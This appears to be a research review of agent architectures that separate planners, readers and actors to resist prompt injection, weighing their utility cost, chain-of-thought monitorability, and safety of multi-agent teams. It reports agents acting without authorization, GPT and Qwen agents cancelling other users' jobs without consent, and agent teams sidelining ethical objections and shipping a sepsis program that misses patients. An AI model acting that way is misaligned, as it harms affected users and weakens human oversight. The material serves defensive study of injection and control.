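*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. With policies on, CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half its success rate without them. The paper cites a similar result for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's creators write that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and suggest asking the user for confirmation.

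The policies reduced performance much more than they improved measured security. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack required an action that a plan for the user's task wouldn't contain, so separation was usually enough to stop it. Policies mattered mainly in the other 47, but even there, CaMeL without policies resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs with one of the models. With policies, it blocked every attack. These were standard attacks, and policies might help more against an attack designed specifically for CaMeL.

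Garby and colleagues also built Randori, an agent whose planner can declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planner can approve the use of that file's contents before anyone opens it. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successful attacks involved a task in which the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and a rule about where data comes from can't determine whether a payment request in the right file is genuine. Without the advance approval, Randori would have blocked the attacks, but it couldn't have done the task either.

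### How much protection does it buy?

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks per model on MultiAgentDojo. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. With CaMeL in each agent, the rate fell to 0.2%, and with secured messages it fell to 0.0%.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with secured messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
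| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the average improvement in security came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose success on legitimate tasks also fell the most. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so CaMeL with secured messages gave it no measurable gain in security on this benchmark, and it lowered the model's success on legitimate tasks by 20.6 points.

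GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable without protection. The benchmark uses a limited set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people found successful attacks against every frontier model tested. Even for the attacks in the benchmark, the 95% confidence interval reaches 0.4%, or 40 successes in 10,000 attempts. A model's resistance can also fail when an attacker tries something new, whereas CaMeL's planner never receives the attacker's instructions and so can't follow them. With a strong model, CaMeL therefore mostly adds protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

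### Tokens and time

Separation also uses extra computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task as an agent without a defense. The medians in the paper's own table give smaller ratios, about 1.8 for input (3,643 tokens against 2,004) and 2.2 for output (585 against 271). The averages give larger ratios, 3.6 for input and 6.1 for output, so a minority of tasks must have used far more tokens than the rest. One likely reason is that CaMeL tries again when a program fails.

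How often the system calls the planner can affect token use more than the separation itself. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, CaMeL wrote its plan once and used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. If that figure covers a single attempt, the five attempts behind the 57% result would use more than nine times as many. Fides, another dual-model system, calls the planner before every action and hides the contents of tool results from it. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent because the planner processed the full history again on each call.

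The extra calls didn't clearly improve the results. On the same 60 tasks, Fides succeeded 33.3% of the time on the first attempt and 66.7% within five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for CaMeL. This suggests that the planner's main problem is missing information, which more chances to plan can't provide.

### Lighter separations

Other designs restrict an agent without hiding all outside text from the component that acts. Some appear to reduce performance much less, but the studies tested them on different tasks and attacks, and not all the studies measured utility. The first two rows of the table share one set of attacks, and the last two share a benchmark, AgentDojo.

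| Design | Legitimate tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and actor with separate tools | Not measured | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor with structured messages | Not measured | 0% |
| Permission gate and sandbox | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Model that cleans tool results | 74.1%, against 83.0% with no defense | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6%, against 83.0% with no defense | 0% |

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, split an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform, into a reader that reads email and an actor that can send it. The two closely resemble the email assistant's reader and payer. They were tested on 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent using gpt-5-mini. When separate tools were the only restriction, two attacks succeeded. When the reader also had to write its summary in a fixed format with fields for the sender, subject,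 summary and action items, none did. When a single agent used the fixed format, 92 succeeded.

This is good evidence that separate tools help, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had already worked once, and some might have failed on a second try even against the single agent. They also didn't test attacks designed for the new system. Malicious content still appeared in 63.7% of the reader's structured summaries, so the actor's resistance to it still mattered. The experiment can't show whether this design sacrifices less task performance than CaMeL, because they didn't measure how many legitimate tasks the pair could complete.

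IsolateGPT separates applications instead of models. It runs each third-party application in its own environment, and a central hub controls what passes between them. Zhou and colleagues classify its protection as structural, like CaMeL's. Their six criteria for rating 50 defenses include the type of guarantee and whether customers can install the defense themselves, but not lost utility, so their comparison can't show which structural defense reduces utility the least.

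Permission rules let an agent read everything but limit what it can do. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) combines a gate that approves or rejects each action with a sandbox that limits where the agent can write files. In the first analysis, the system completed 79.6% of legitimate tasks. Five of the eleven refusals came from errors in the researchers' model of the sandbox, and correcting them raised the figure to 88.9%. The other six happened because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so the sandbox refused actions that the gate had approved. Much of the measured loss in completed tasks thus came from a mismatch that a developer could fix. However, the system was less secure than CaMeL, since it permitted 9 of 117 attempts to get around its rules.

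Accurate security rules become harder to write as an agent gets more tools. Li and colleagues found that Progent, which sets permissions for each tool call, lost much of its utility on the AgentDyn benchmark. The average AgentDyn task offers 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

Another option is to clean the data before the agent reads it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a second model rewrite every tool result and remove anything that looked like a malicious instruction. With GPT-4o, this lowered utility on AgentDojo by about nine points and stopped all the standard attacks. CaMeL's utility was about 29 points below the undefended agent's, but the team took that figure from earlier work because they couldn't fully reproduce it. Cleaning was also faster than CaMeL on banking and messaging tasks. Without an attack, it took 27 seconds per task and CaMeL took 33. During an attack, it took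 28 seconds and CaMeL took 65.

The cleaning model can't guarantee security, because it removes only the attacks it recognizes. Some attacks got through when Bhagwatkar and colleagues adapted them to the defense. Filters can also remove instructions that the agent needs. On AgentDyn, two other filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced utility almost to zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. If a filter deleted the printing company's request to log in to its portal, the assistant couldn't pay the invoice, just as CaMeL couldn't.

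## Do restricted parts make the whole system safer?

A loss of performance counts as a safety tax only if the system becomes safer in return. Hiding outside text from the planner stops prompt injection. Researchers have also proposed splitting systems so that people can check their reasoning piece by piece and no single component can do much harm. The evidence for these two benefits is more mixed, and in several experiments a team of agents behaved less safely than a single agent using the same model.

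### Reasoning in separate pieces

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or models can divide a task into small, mostly independent subtasks. If it holds, a supervisor who can't judge a long legal opinion could still check answers to short questions about single clauses. Iterated amplification relies on the same idea. Developers train a stronger system on the combined answers of weaker ones, then use it to help with the parts of even harder questions. As Dung and Mai explain, the safety argument is that everything the stronger system can do originates in human supervision.

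Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model reached its answer. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and compared three methods. The model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought), wrote and answered subquestions in one context, or answered each subquestion in a separate context without seeing the original question. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asked when each band formed and then compared the dates.

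| | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Dividing the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and keeping the parts in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8.

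The second row measures how much the model relied on its reasoning. The researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue, and asked for an answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't needed that reasoning. The last row measures hidden influence. The written reasoning never mentioned the user's suggestion, so a person reading it couldn't have known why the model changed its answer.

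Separate contexts helped because the model couldn't see the suggestion while it answered the subquestions. It could still see the original question when it combined the results, which may explain the remaining loss. Subtracting the losses from the normal scores gives an accuracy of about 65% for step-by-step reasoning and 73% for separate contexts. The most restricted method was therefore the least accurate of the three on neutral questions and the most accurate when the user was wrong. It had no clear advantage against another bias, in which the answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A".

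A model that relies on its written reasoning is also more vulnerable to mistakes in it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. The model then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning problems. It mostly ignored the altered step on easy problems and relied most on its written reasoning on hard ones, where a wrong step caused the most wrong answers. Jia and Mu point out that an agent can receive such a step from a sub-agent. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason was less likely to follow the wrong step.

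### Can people still read the reasoning?

Reasoning models have reduced the need for separate contexts, at least for some hidden influences. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues such as a professor's opinion to multiple-choice questions. When the opinion changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. But when a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model's rate of acknowledgment was near zero. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that frontier models' explanations of their own behavior help observers predict what the models will do.

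The newest models may reverse some of this progress. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar difficulties with their newest models. This could make unauthorized actions harder to catch. After the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents acted without authorization, OpenAI said that monitoring their reasoning would probably have caught the activity if the monitor had been running.

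Splitting a system could become more valuable if the reasoning inside each component were hidden, because components usually exchange text that a supervisor could still read. But a message can leave out the real reason for a result. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a gap between what open-weight reasoning models write while thinking and what they include in their answers. A handoff that contains only the answer would omit anything the model acknowledged only in its thinking.

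Even faithful reasoning may not help a supervisor catch mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes one study in which a monitor failed despite evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer, and another in which a monitor succeeded although nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful. Measuring accuracy can't replace testing whether reasoning is faithful or whether a monitor can catch mistakes, since *RFEval* (2026) found that accuracy doesn't reliably indicate faithful reasoning. A developer who splits a system to make it easier to check would have to test whether reviewers catch more bad behavior as a result.

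### Safe parts in an unsafe combination

Checking each component separately can miss a danger that arises only when components work together. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) states this as a theorem about capabilities and the rules for combining them. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure, which is the set plus everything the rules can produce from it, contains no forbidden capability.

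Spera illustrates the rules with travel booking. Suppose a travel agency doesn't want its software to sell discounted packages, and the software follows three rules:

- An agent that can book flights can also arrange insurance.
- An agent that can book hotels can also recommend local activities.
- Flight booking, hotel booking and insurance together make it possible to sell a package.

The closures of a flight agent, a hotel agent and a team of both are

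cl({flights}) = {flights, insurance}

cl({hotels}) = {hotels, activities}

cl({flights, hotels}) = {flights, hotels, insurance, activities, packages}.

Each agent passes the safety test on its own, but the team can sell packages. This couldn't happen if every rule had only one precondition, because a team could then reach only what one of its members could already reach.

Spera's proof uses an even smaller example, with two harmless capabilities that together produce a forbidden one. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades and presents the contribution as a precise version for AI agents. (Spera also has a provisional patent on the method.)

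The theorem doesn't favor a single agent, since one that could book both flights and hotels could also sell the package. In fact, Spera proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so taking a capability away never creates a new danger in this model. The theorem does mean that developers have to test the team as well as its members. With a known list of rules, they can do this quickly by calculating the closure of everything the team can do. Listing all the smallest unsafe combinations in advance can take much longer, because their number can grow exponentially. (Spera classifies even the test of whether one combination is a smallest unsafe one as computationally hard. But it requires only one closure calculation for the combination and one for each capability removed from it.)

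Real systems fit these assumptions only partly. The model treats a team as if its members pooled all their capabilities, while a restricted design controls what passes between them. In the email assistant, the reader can find a thief's account number and the payer can send money, but the list of approved accounts prevents them from paying the thief. The model also requires someone to write down every rule, and a language model might find a combination that nobody listed. Finally, the model forbids capabilities rather than particular uses of them, so it cannot allow payments to a supplier while forbidding payments to a thief, because both require the same payment tool.

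Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two tool-use benchmarks included a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both flight and hotel prices to find the best combination. The figure suggests that combinations are common, but it doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. Peters-Gill and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a security problem. They found that protecting each agent individually with CaMeL left the messages between agents vulnerable.

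### Who checks the whole result?

A team of agents can also cause harm without an attacker or a forbidden capability. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics, such as increasing a bank's profit from loans. On average, teams met the business goals better than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed to proposals without considering ethics. When other agents objected, their teammates ignored them and stopped sending them emails.

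Single agents also refused some of the consulting tasks, but excluding refusals narrowed the ethics gap by only about 22%. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the cause by comparing a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

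No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the cost limit, so the agents had to choose between the two. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and about five points or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending 50 news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't predict a team's behavior from the model's general ability or from its results on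 another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for others to solve. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real patient records, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it missed patients.

Across all five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24.1 points. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, a reduction of 84%. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them at random, so the 84% reduction doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

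The table shows the average effect of each change meant to make the teams safer, in percentage points above the ordinary team's safety score. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles without misinformation in the second.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
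| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Combining a safety lead with a safety document was the most reliable change, although it didn't fully close the gap on the news task. The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document listed requirements for the whole system, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. Group chat helped some models but wasn't reliable. On the sepsis task, the gap also remained when agents reviewed each other's work, when every coder was told to take responsibility for safety, and when coders had to report concerns to the manager.

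This experiment measured the effect of dividing work, not of restricting permissions. Every coder could already run the whole program and edit the shared files, but most stayed within their assignments. Strict permissions could make the problem worse, because an agent that can't open the other modules can't test them together. The successful repair, a safety lead who can change any file, also conflicts with least privilege and creates an attractive target for an attacker. A developer could instead let the lead test everything and block a release but not edit the code, though the study didn't test that design.

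The safety scores also measure only one of the two conflicting goals. A program that treated every patient would score 100% on sepsis, however much it cost. A lower score means that the team gave more weight to the budget, which it was also told to respect. Shen and colleagues also found that the gap nearly disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5 in the consulting and sepsis tasks, though not in the news task, and they found no consistent gap with GPT models.

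### One agent for each user

Developers can also split a system by user, giving each person an agent that acts only for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a coordinator, one agent that serves everyone. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings in which users shared something limited: a token budget for research, a queue for releasing code, a full clinic calendar, and a group order or booking.

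The table compares coordinators with teams whose agents could message each other. For the first two settings, it shows the value achieved as a share of the best possible result. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
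| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code releases | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Each group ordering or booking scenario included one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team. It also did better in the nine scenarios where the request concerned safety, such as needing to eat early because of a medication schedule.

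With the token budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size, whether the lead controlled the jobs or only gave advice.

GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A permission rule could prevent this by letting each agent change only its own user's jobs. But runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so the rule might lower the group's performance while protecting individual users.

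In the group orders, the problem was often timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the request was in its context at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these runs honored the request, compared with 45.5% when cases were rerun unchanged. Allowing only a lead agent to check out gave 47.4%, little better than an unchanged rerun, because the lead agent could still lack the necessary information.

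More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they shared only patient notes and a calendar, and 69.5% when they could also message each other. Clearer instructions helped much more. With instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team succeeded 95.3% of the time, more often than the ordinary coordinator.

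These scores don't measure privacy or resistance to attack. A coordinator has every user's request in one context, so a malicious message from one user could affect decisions for all of them. Separate agents could contain that damage if each had access only to its own user's data and accounts.

### What restrictions can still prevent

Restricting a component limits the damage it can do, even when the components are poorly coordinated. Spera's result about subsets supports this argument for least privilege, as long as designers also check what the components can do together.

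If a harmful act needs two capabilities, designers can guard against it by giving each one to a different component, much as a company might require two signatures on a large check. As with voting, the protection is weaker if both components tend to make the same mistakes.

Dung and Mai make the same point about layers of safety techniques. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated. Two copies of one model may accept the same false invoice, so a spending limit in ordinary code makes a better second layer than another copy. The second layer must also make its own check, because an attacker needs to fool only the reader if the payer sends whatever amount the reader requests.

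The various ways of splitting a system address different harms:

| Split | Harm it can reduce | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Subquestions in separate contexts | Hidden influences on an answer | A wrong partial answer can spread |
| A planner that can't read outside text | Unauthorized actions ordered by that text | False data can still change an amount |
| Different tools and permissions | Damage by one faulty or hijacked component | Components can combine their powers |
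| Different assignments with full access | None by itself | Agents may leave safety to each other |
| One agent per user, with separate access | Leaks and interference between users | Agents may handle shared resources badly |

In the email assistant, a list of approved accounts and a spending limit would prevent large thefts even if an attacker controlled the reader. They wouldn't stop the assistant from paying a genuine invoice twice because the reader and the payer were each designed as if the other kept track of past payments. To catch that mistake, the firm needs a component that can read both the invoices and the payment history. This component could be allowed to block payments but not make them.

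## Does the cost shrink as models improve?

Better models affect the cost of a safety split in two opposite ways. A team tends to add less to what a strong model can do alone, so a developer who splits a system for safety gets less performance in return. But a strong model also loses less when a designer hides information from it. An invented example shows how the two trends can combine:

| System | Weaker model | Stronger model |
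|---|---|---|
| Single agent with full access | 60% | 90% |
| Team with full access | 75% | 91% |
| Team with restrictions | 65% | 88% |

The restrictions lower the team's score by ten points with the weaker model and by only three with the stronger one. Yet the restricted team scores five points above the single agent with the weaker model and two points below it with the stronger one. A developer using the weaker model would want a team anyway, but most developers using the stronger one would choose the single agent, so the tokens a team uses for coordination become part of the safety tax.

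### Smaller gains from teamwork

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) compared the gains earlier researchers reported for teams of agents using ChatGPT with the gains from teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gain fell from 20.7 percentage points to 3.0 on HumanEval and from 16.0 to 1.2 on MBPP, both programming benchmarks, and from 8.0 to 0.8 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

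The ChatGPT figures came from the researchers who introduced the teams, who had reason to present them favorably. Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original gain for one of the programming teams, so they rewrote its prompts and removed an agent. The table compares that team's gain, in percentage points, across models using results from their appendix, where they ran every model themselves.

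| Benchmark | ChatGPT, as published | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +20.7 | +34.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | +3.0 |
| MBPP | +16.0 | −5.6 | −1.8 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K | +8.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

In these runs, only GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval shows a large gain that later disappeared. Elsewhere, the teams added little even to weak models. The study is therefore good evidence that teams helped little on these benchmarks by 2025, but weaker evidence that they had helped much more before.

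The pattern is different on harder problems. Gao and colleagues also tested teams of three debaters on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by the team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 | 23 |
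| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 55 |

The weakest models could hardly solve any of the problems, with or without a team. The gain from using a team was largest for a model of moderate ability and shrank once a single agent could solve nearly everything. As models improve, teams may therefore still help, but on harder tasks. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a team is less likely to help above a threshold of roughly 45%. The AIME teams wrote about 11 times as many tokens as the single agent, so extra attempts could explain much of their gain.

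One of the study's comparisons is weak evidence about architecture because the teams used older models than the single agent. The single agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 24 of 30 small programs correctly. The ChatDev team wrote 10 correctly and the MetaGPT team 11, in programs taken from an existing collection of runs.

Gao and colleagues attribute the small gains to the hardest part of each task. If a model can't do that part, assigning it to an agent with a narrower role seldom helps, and if the model can, a single agent usually succeeds too. The team and the single agent either both succeeded or both failed in about 80% of cases. When the researchers truncated an analyst's message to the coding agent, they found that only about the first quarter of it improved the result, and that stronger models wrote good code without the message.

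Results with newer models are mixed. In CooperBench's rerun with GPT-5.5, a structured pair of agents scored five points higher than a single agent, though the pair may have used more computation. The expert-designed team for share-price problems greatly improved GPT-5's results but didn't improve GPT-4o's. A better model can increase the gain from dividing the work when the parts are independent and each is hard enough to require a good model.

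### Planning without seeing the data

The second trend is clearest in tests of CaMeL, the design whose planner never reads outside text. When messages between agents were secured, CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score on legitimate tasks by 53.7 points and GPT-5.5's by only 20.6. Two abilities could explain much of this difference.

The first is foresight. In the earlier example of a task with three surprises, a planner with an 80% chance of foreseeing each one covers all three about half the time. With a 95% chance, it covers all three 86% of the time. An unrestricted agent gains less from the same improvement because it can deal with surprises as they arise.

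The other ability is writing code. A typical CaMeL plan for AgentDojo is a 52-line program. If every line has to work and each is right 99% of the time, the whole program works 59% of the time, rising to 95% if each line is right 99.9% of the time. Small errors do less harm when an agent reads each result before it acts again. A CaMeL planner can rewrite a program that crashes, but it can't detect that a program has extracted the wrong amount from an invoice.

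GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-4.1 in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much either ability contributed. The trend also has exceptions. On the industrial-equipment benchmark, Claude Fable 5 lost about as much as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Better planning also can't remove the part of the loss that comes from the security guarantee. As models improve, the loss should therefore fall toward a minimum set by how often outside text has to determine the agent's next step.

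### Moving exact work into ordinary code

A designer can also reduce what the model has to do. Gowda (2026) argues in *Decompose, Don't Expand* that many tasks people give to models contain parts with an exact answer, which ordinary code can find. When code handles those parts, its accuracy on them doesn't depend on the model.

Gowda tested this on a program for editing 3D scenes. For a request such as "make Maya's jacket red", the system has to find the right object, choose the operation (changing a color) and extract the value (red). It also has to split up requests that contain several operations and, as a separate task, name unlabeled objects. At first, the model did all of this. Gowda then had ordinary code find the objects, choose the operation and split up requests whenever the wording was unambiguous. The model still extracted values, named objects and handled unclear cases.

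The test used nine models, from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to Claude Fable 5.1, without additional training. The table shows accuracy before and after the change for three of them.

| Task | Test items | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 14B | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | 22 | 9% → 86% | 95% → 86% | 100% → 86% |
| Finding the object | 22 | 5% → 91% | 45% → 91% | 68% → 91% |
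| Extracting values | 22 | 68% → 86% | 95% → 91% | 95% → 91% |
| Several operations | 13 | 0% → 85% | 62% → 85% | 85% → 85% |
| Naming an object | 9 | 67% → 67% | 89% → 89% | 100% → 100% |
| All tasks | 88 | 27% → 85% | 77% → 89% | 89% → 90% |

After the change, all nine models scored 86% on choosing the operation, and eight of them scored 91% on finding the object. The gap between the smallest model and Fable 5.1 shrank from 62 points to five. The smallest model's average response also fell from 1,385 tokens to 26, and its time for a full test run fell from 92.3 seconds to 11.3.

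The code also limited the strongest models. On their own, six of the nine models had chosen the right operation for 21 or 22 of the 22 requests, but the code chose correctly for only 19. Fable 5.1 gained only one point overall, because its improvement in finding objects barely outweighed its other losses. Code doesn't improve when a developer switches to a better model, so a division of labor that helps today's small model may limit its successor unless somebody updates the code.

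The test set is so small that one more correct answer changes a 22-item score by 4.5 points, and 19 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of about 65% to 97%. Most results for the Claude models come from a single run, and all the measurements concern one program that Gowda wrote. The method also requires someone to label the objects in advance. Gowda suggests that it suits databases and file systems, where everything has a name and the list of operations is fixed, but not images or prose.

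The email assistant has several parts of this kind. Code can match a supplier to an approved account, subtract a discount and check whether the firm has already paid an invoice. A model would still be needed to interpret an unusual email thread. This split helps with safety because a person can review the code, and hostile text can't give it new instructions. However, even correct code can produce a wrong result from a false number.

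### Models trained to lead a team

Most of the teams in this report use models that weren't trained to work together. Such training could make teams more competitive, even if prompting alone brings them smaller gains. Moonshot AI describes an example in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on a model that can direct many parallel copies of itself, an arrangement Moonshot calls an agent swarm. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one public industrial system in its sample, Kimi K2.5, whose developer disclosed training the directing model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. The swarm could contain up to 100 subagents, and Moonshot reported up to 300 for K2.6, the model's successor.

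During training, only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which of many agents made the mistake. The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards starting subagents, since an orchestrator otherwise tends to end up doing everything itself. That reward alone could lead it to start many useless subagents, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term rewards the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only the last term.

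Moonshot also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents and one more to write the answer, and the subagents take 8, 10 and 12 steps. The total is 32 steps, but only 14 are critical. The limit therefore encourages speed without directly penalizing the 18 steps taken by the two faster subagents.

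On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. But a single agent reached 74.9% when the software discarded old material from its context, so about four-fifths of the 17.8-point difference could come from better context management. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast. These comparisons didn't control for the number of tokens used, so the speed gain is better established than any accuracy gain from using multiple agents.

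A trained swarm doesn't automatically provide security boundaries. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a swarm as a system whose orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, model, tools and context while the task is running. The orchestrator therefore sets the boundaries, and Moonshot's published reward has no term for withholding tools that a subagent doesn't need. A developer could add limits in ordinary code, for example by refusing to start any subagent that can both read outside email and make payments. Training the orchestrator under those limits might reduce the performance lost to them, because it could learn to divide tasks in ways the limits allow.

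### Teams compressed into one model

Developers can also use a team of agents during training and then deploy a single agent. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another model or system. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned runs of multi-agent systems into examples in which one model plays each role and calls each tool in turn. They trained a model to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software could check.

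*GAP* (2025) describes the result as a smaller model that can rival much larger ones and complex systems at a far lower running cost. On BrowseComp, however, *A²FM* (2025) reports 11.1% for the distilled search model and 13.7% for OAgents, an agent framework that uses GPT-4.1. The two use different underlying models, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much skill was lost in distillation.

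Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, distilled debates among five copies of a model. They favored examples in which an agent started with a mistake and corrected it after criticism. They compared three kinds of training:

- The student imitates the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
- The student learns from several different correct solutions to the same problem.
- A second model scores each step of the student's reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards good steps.

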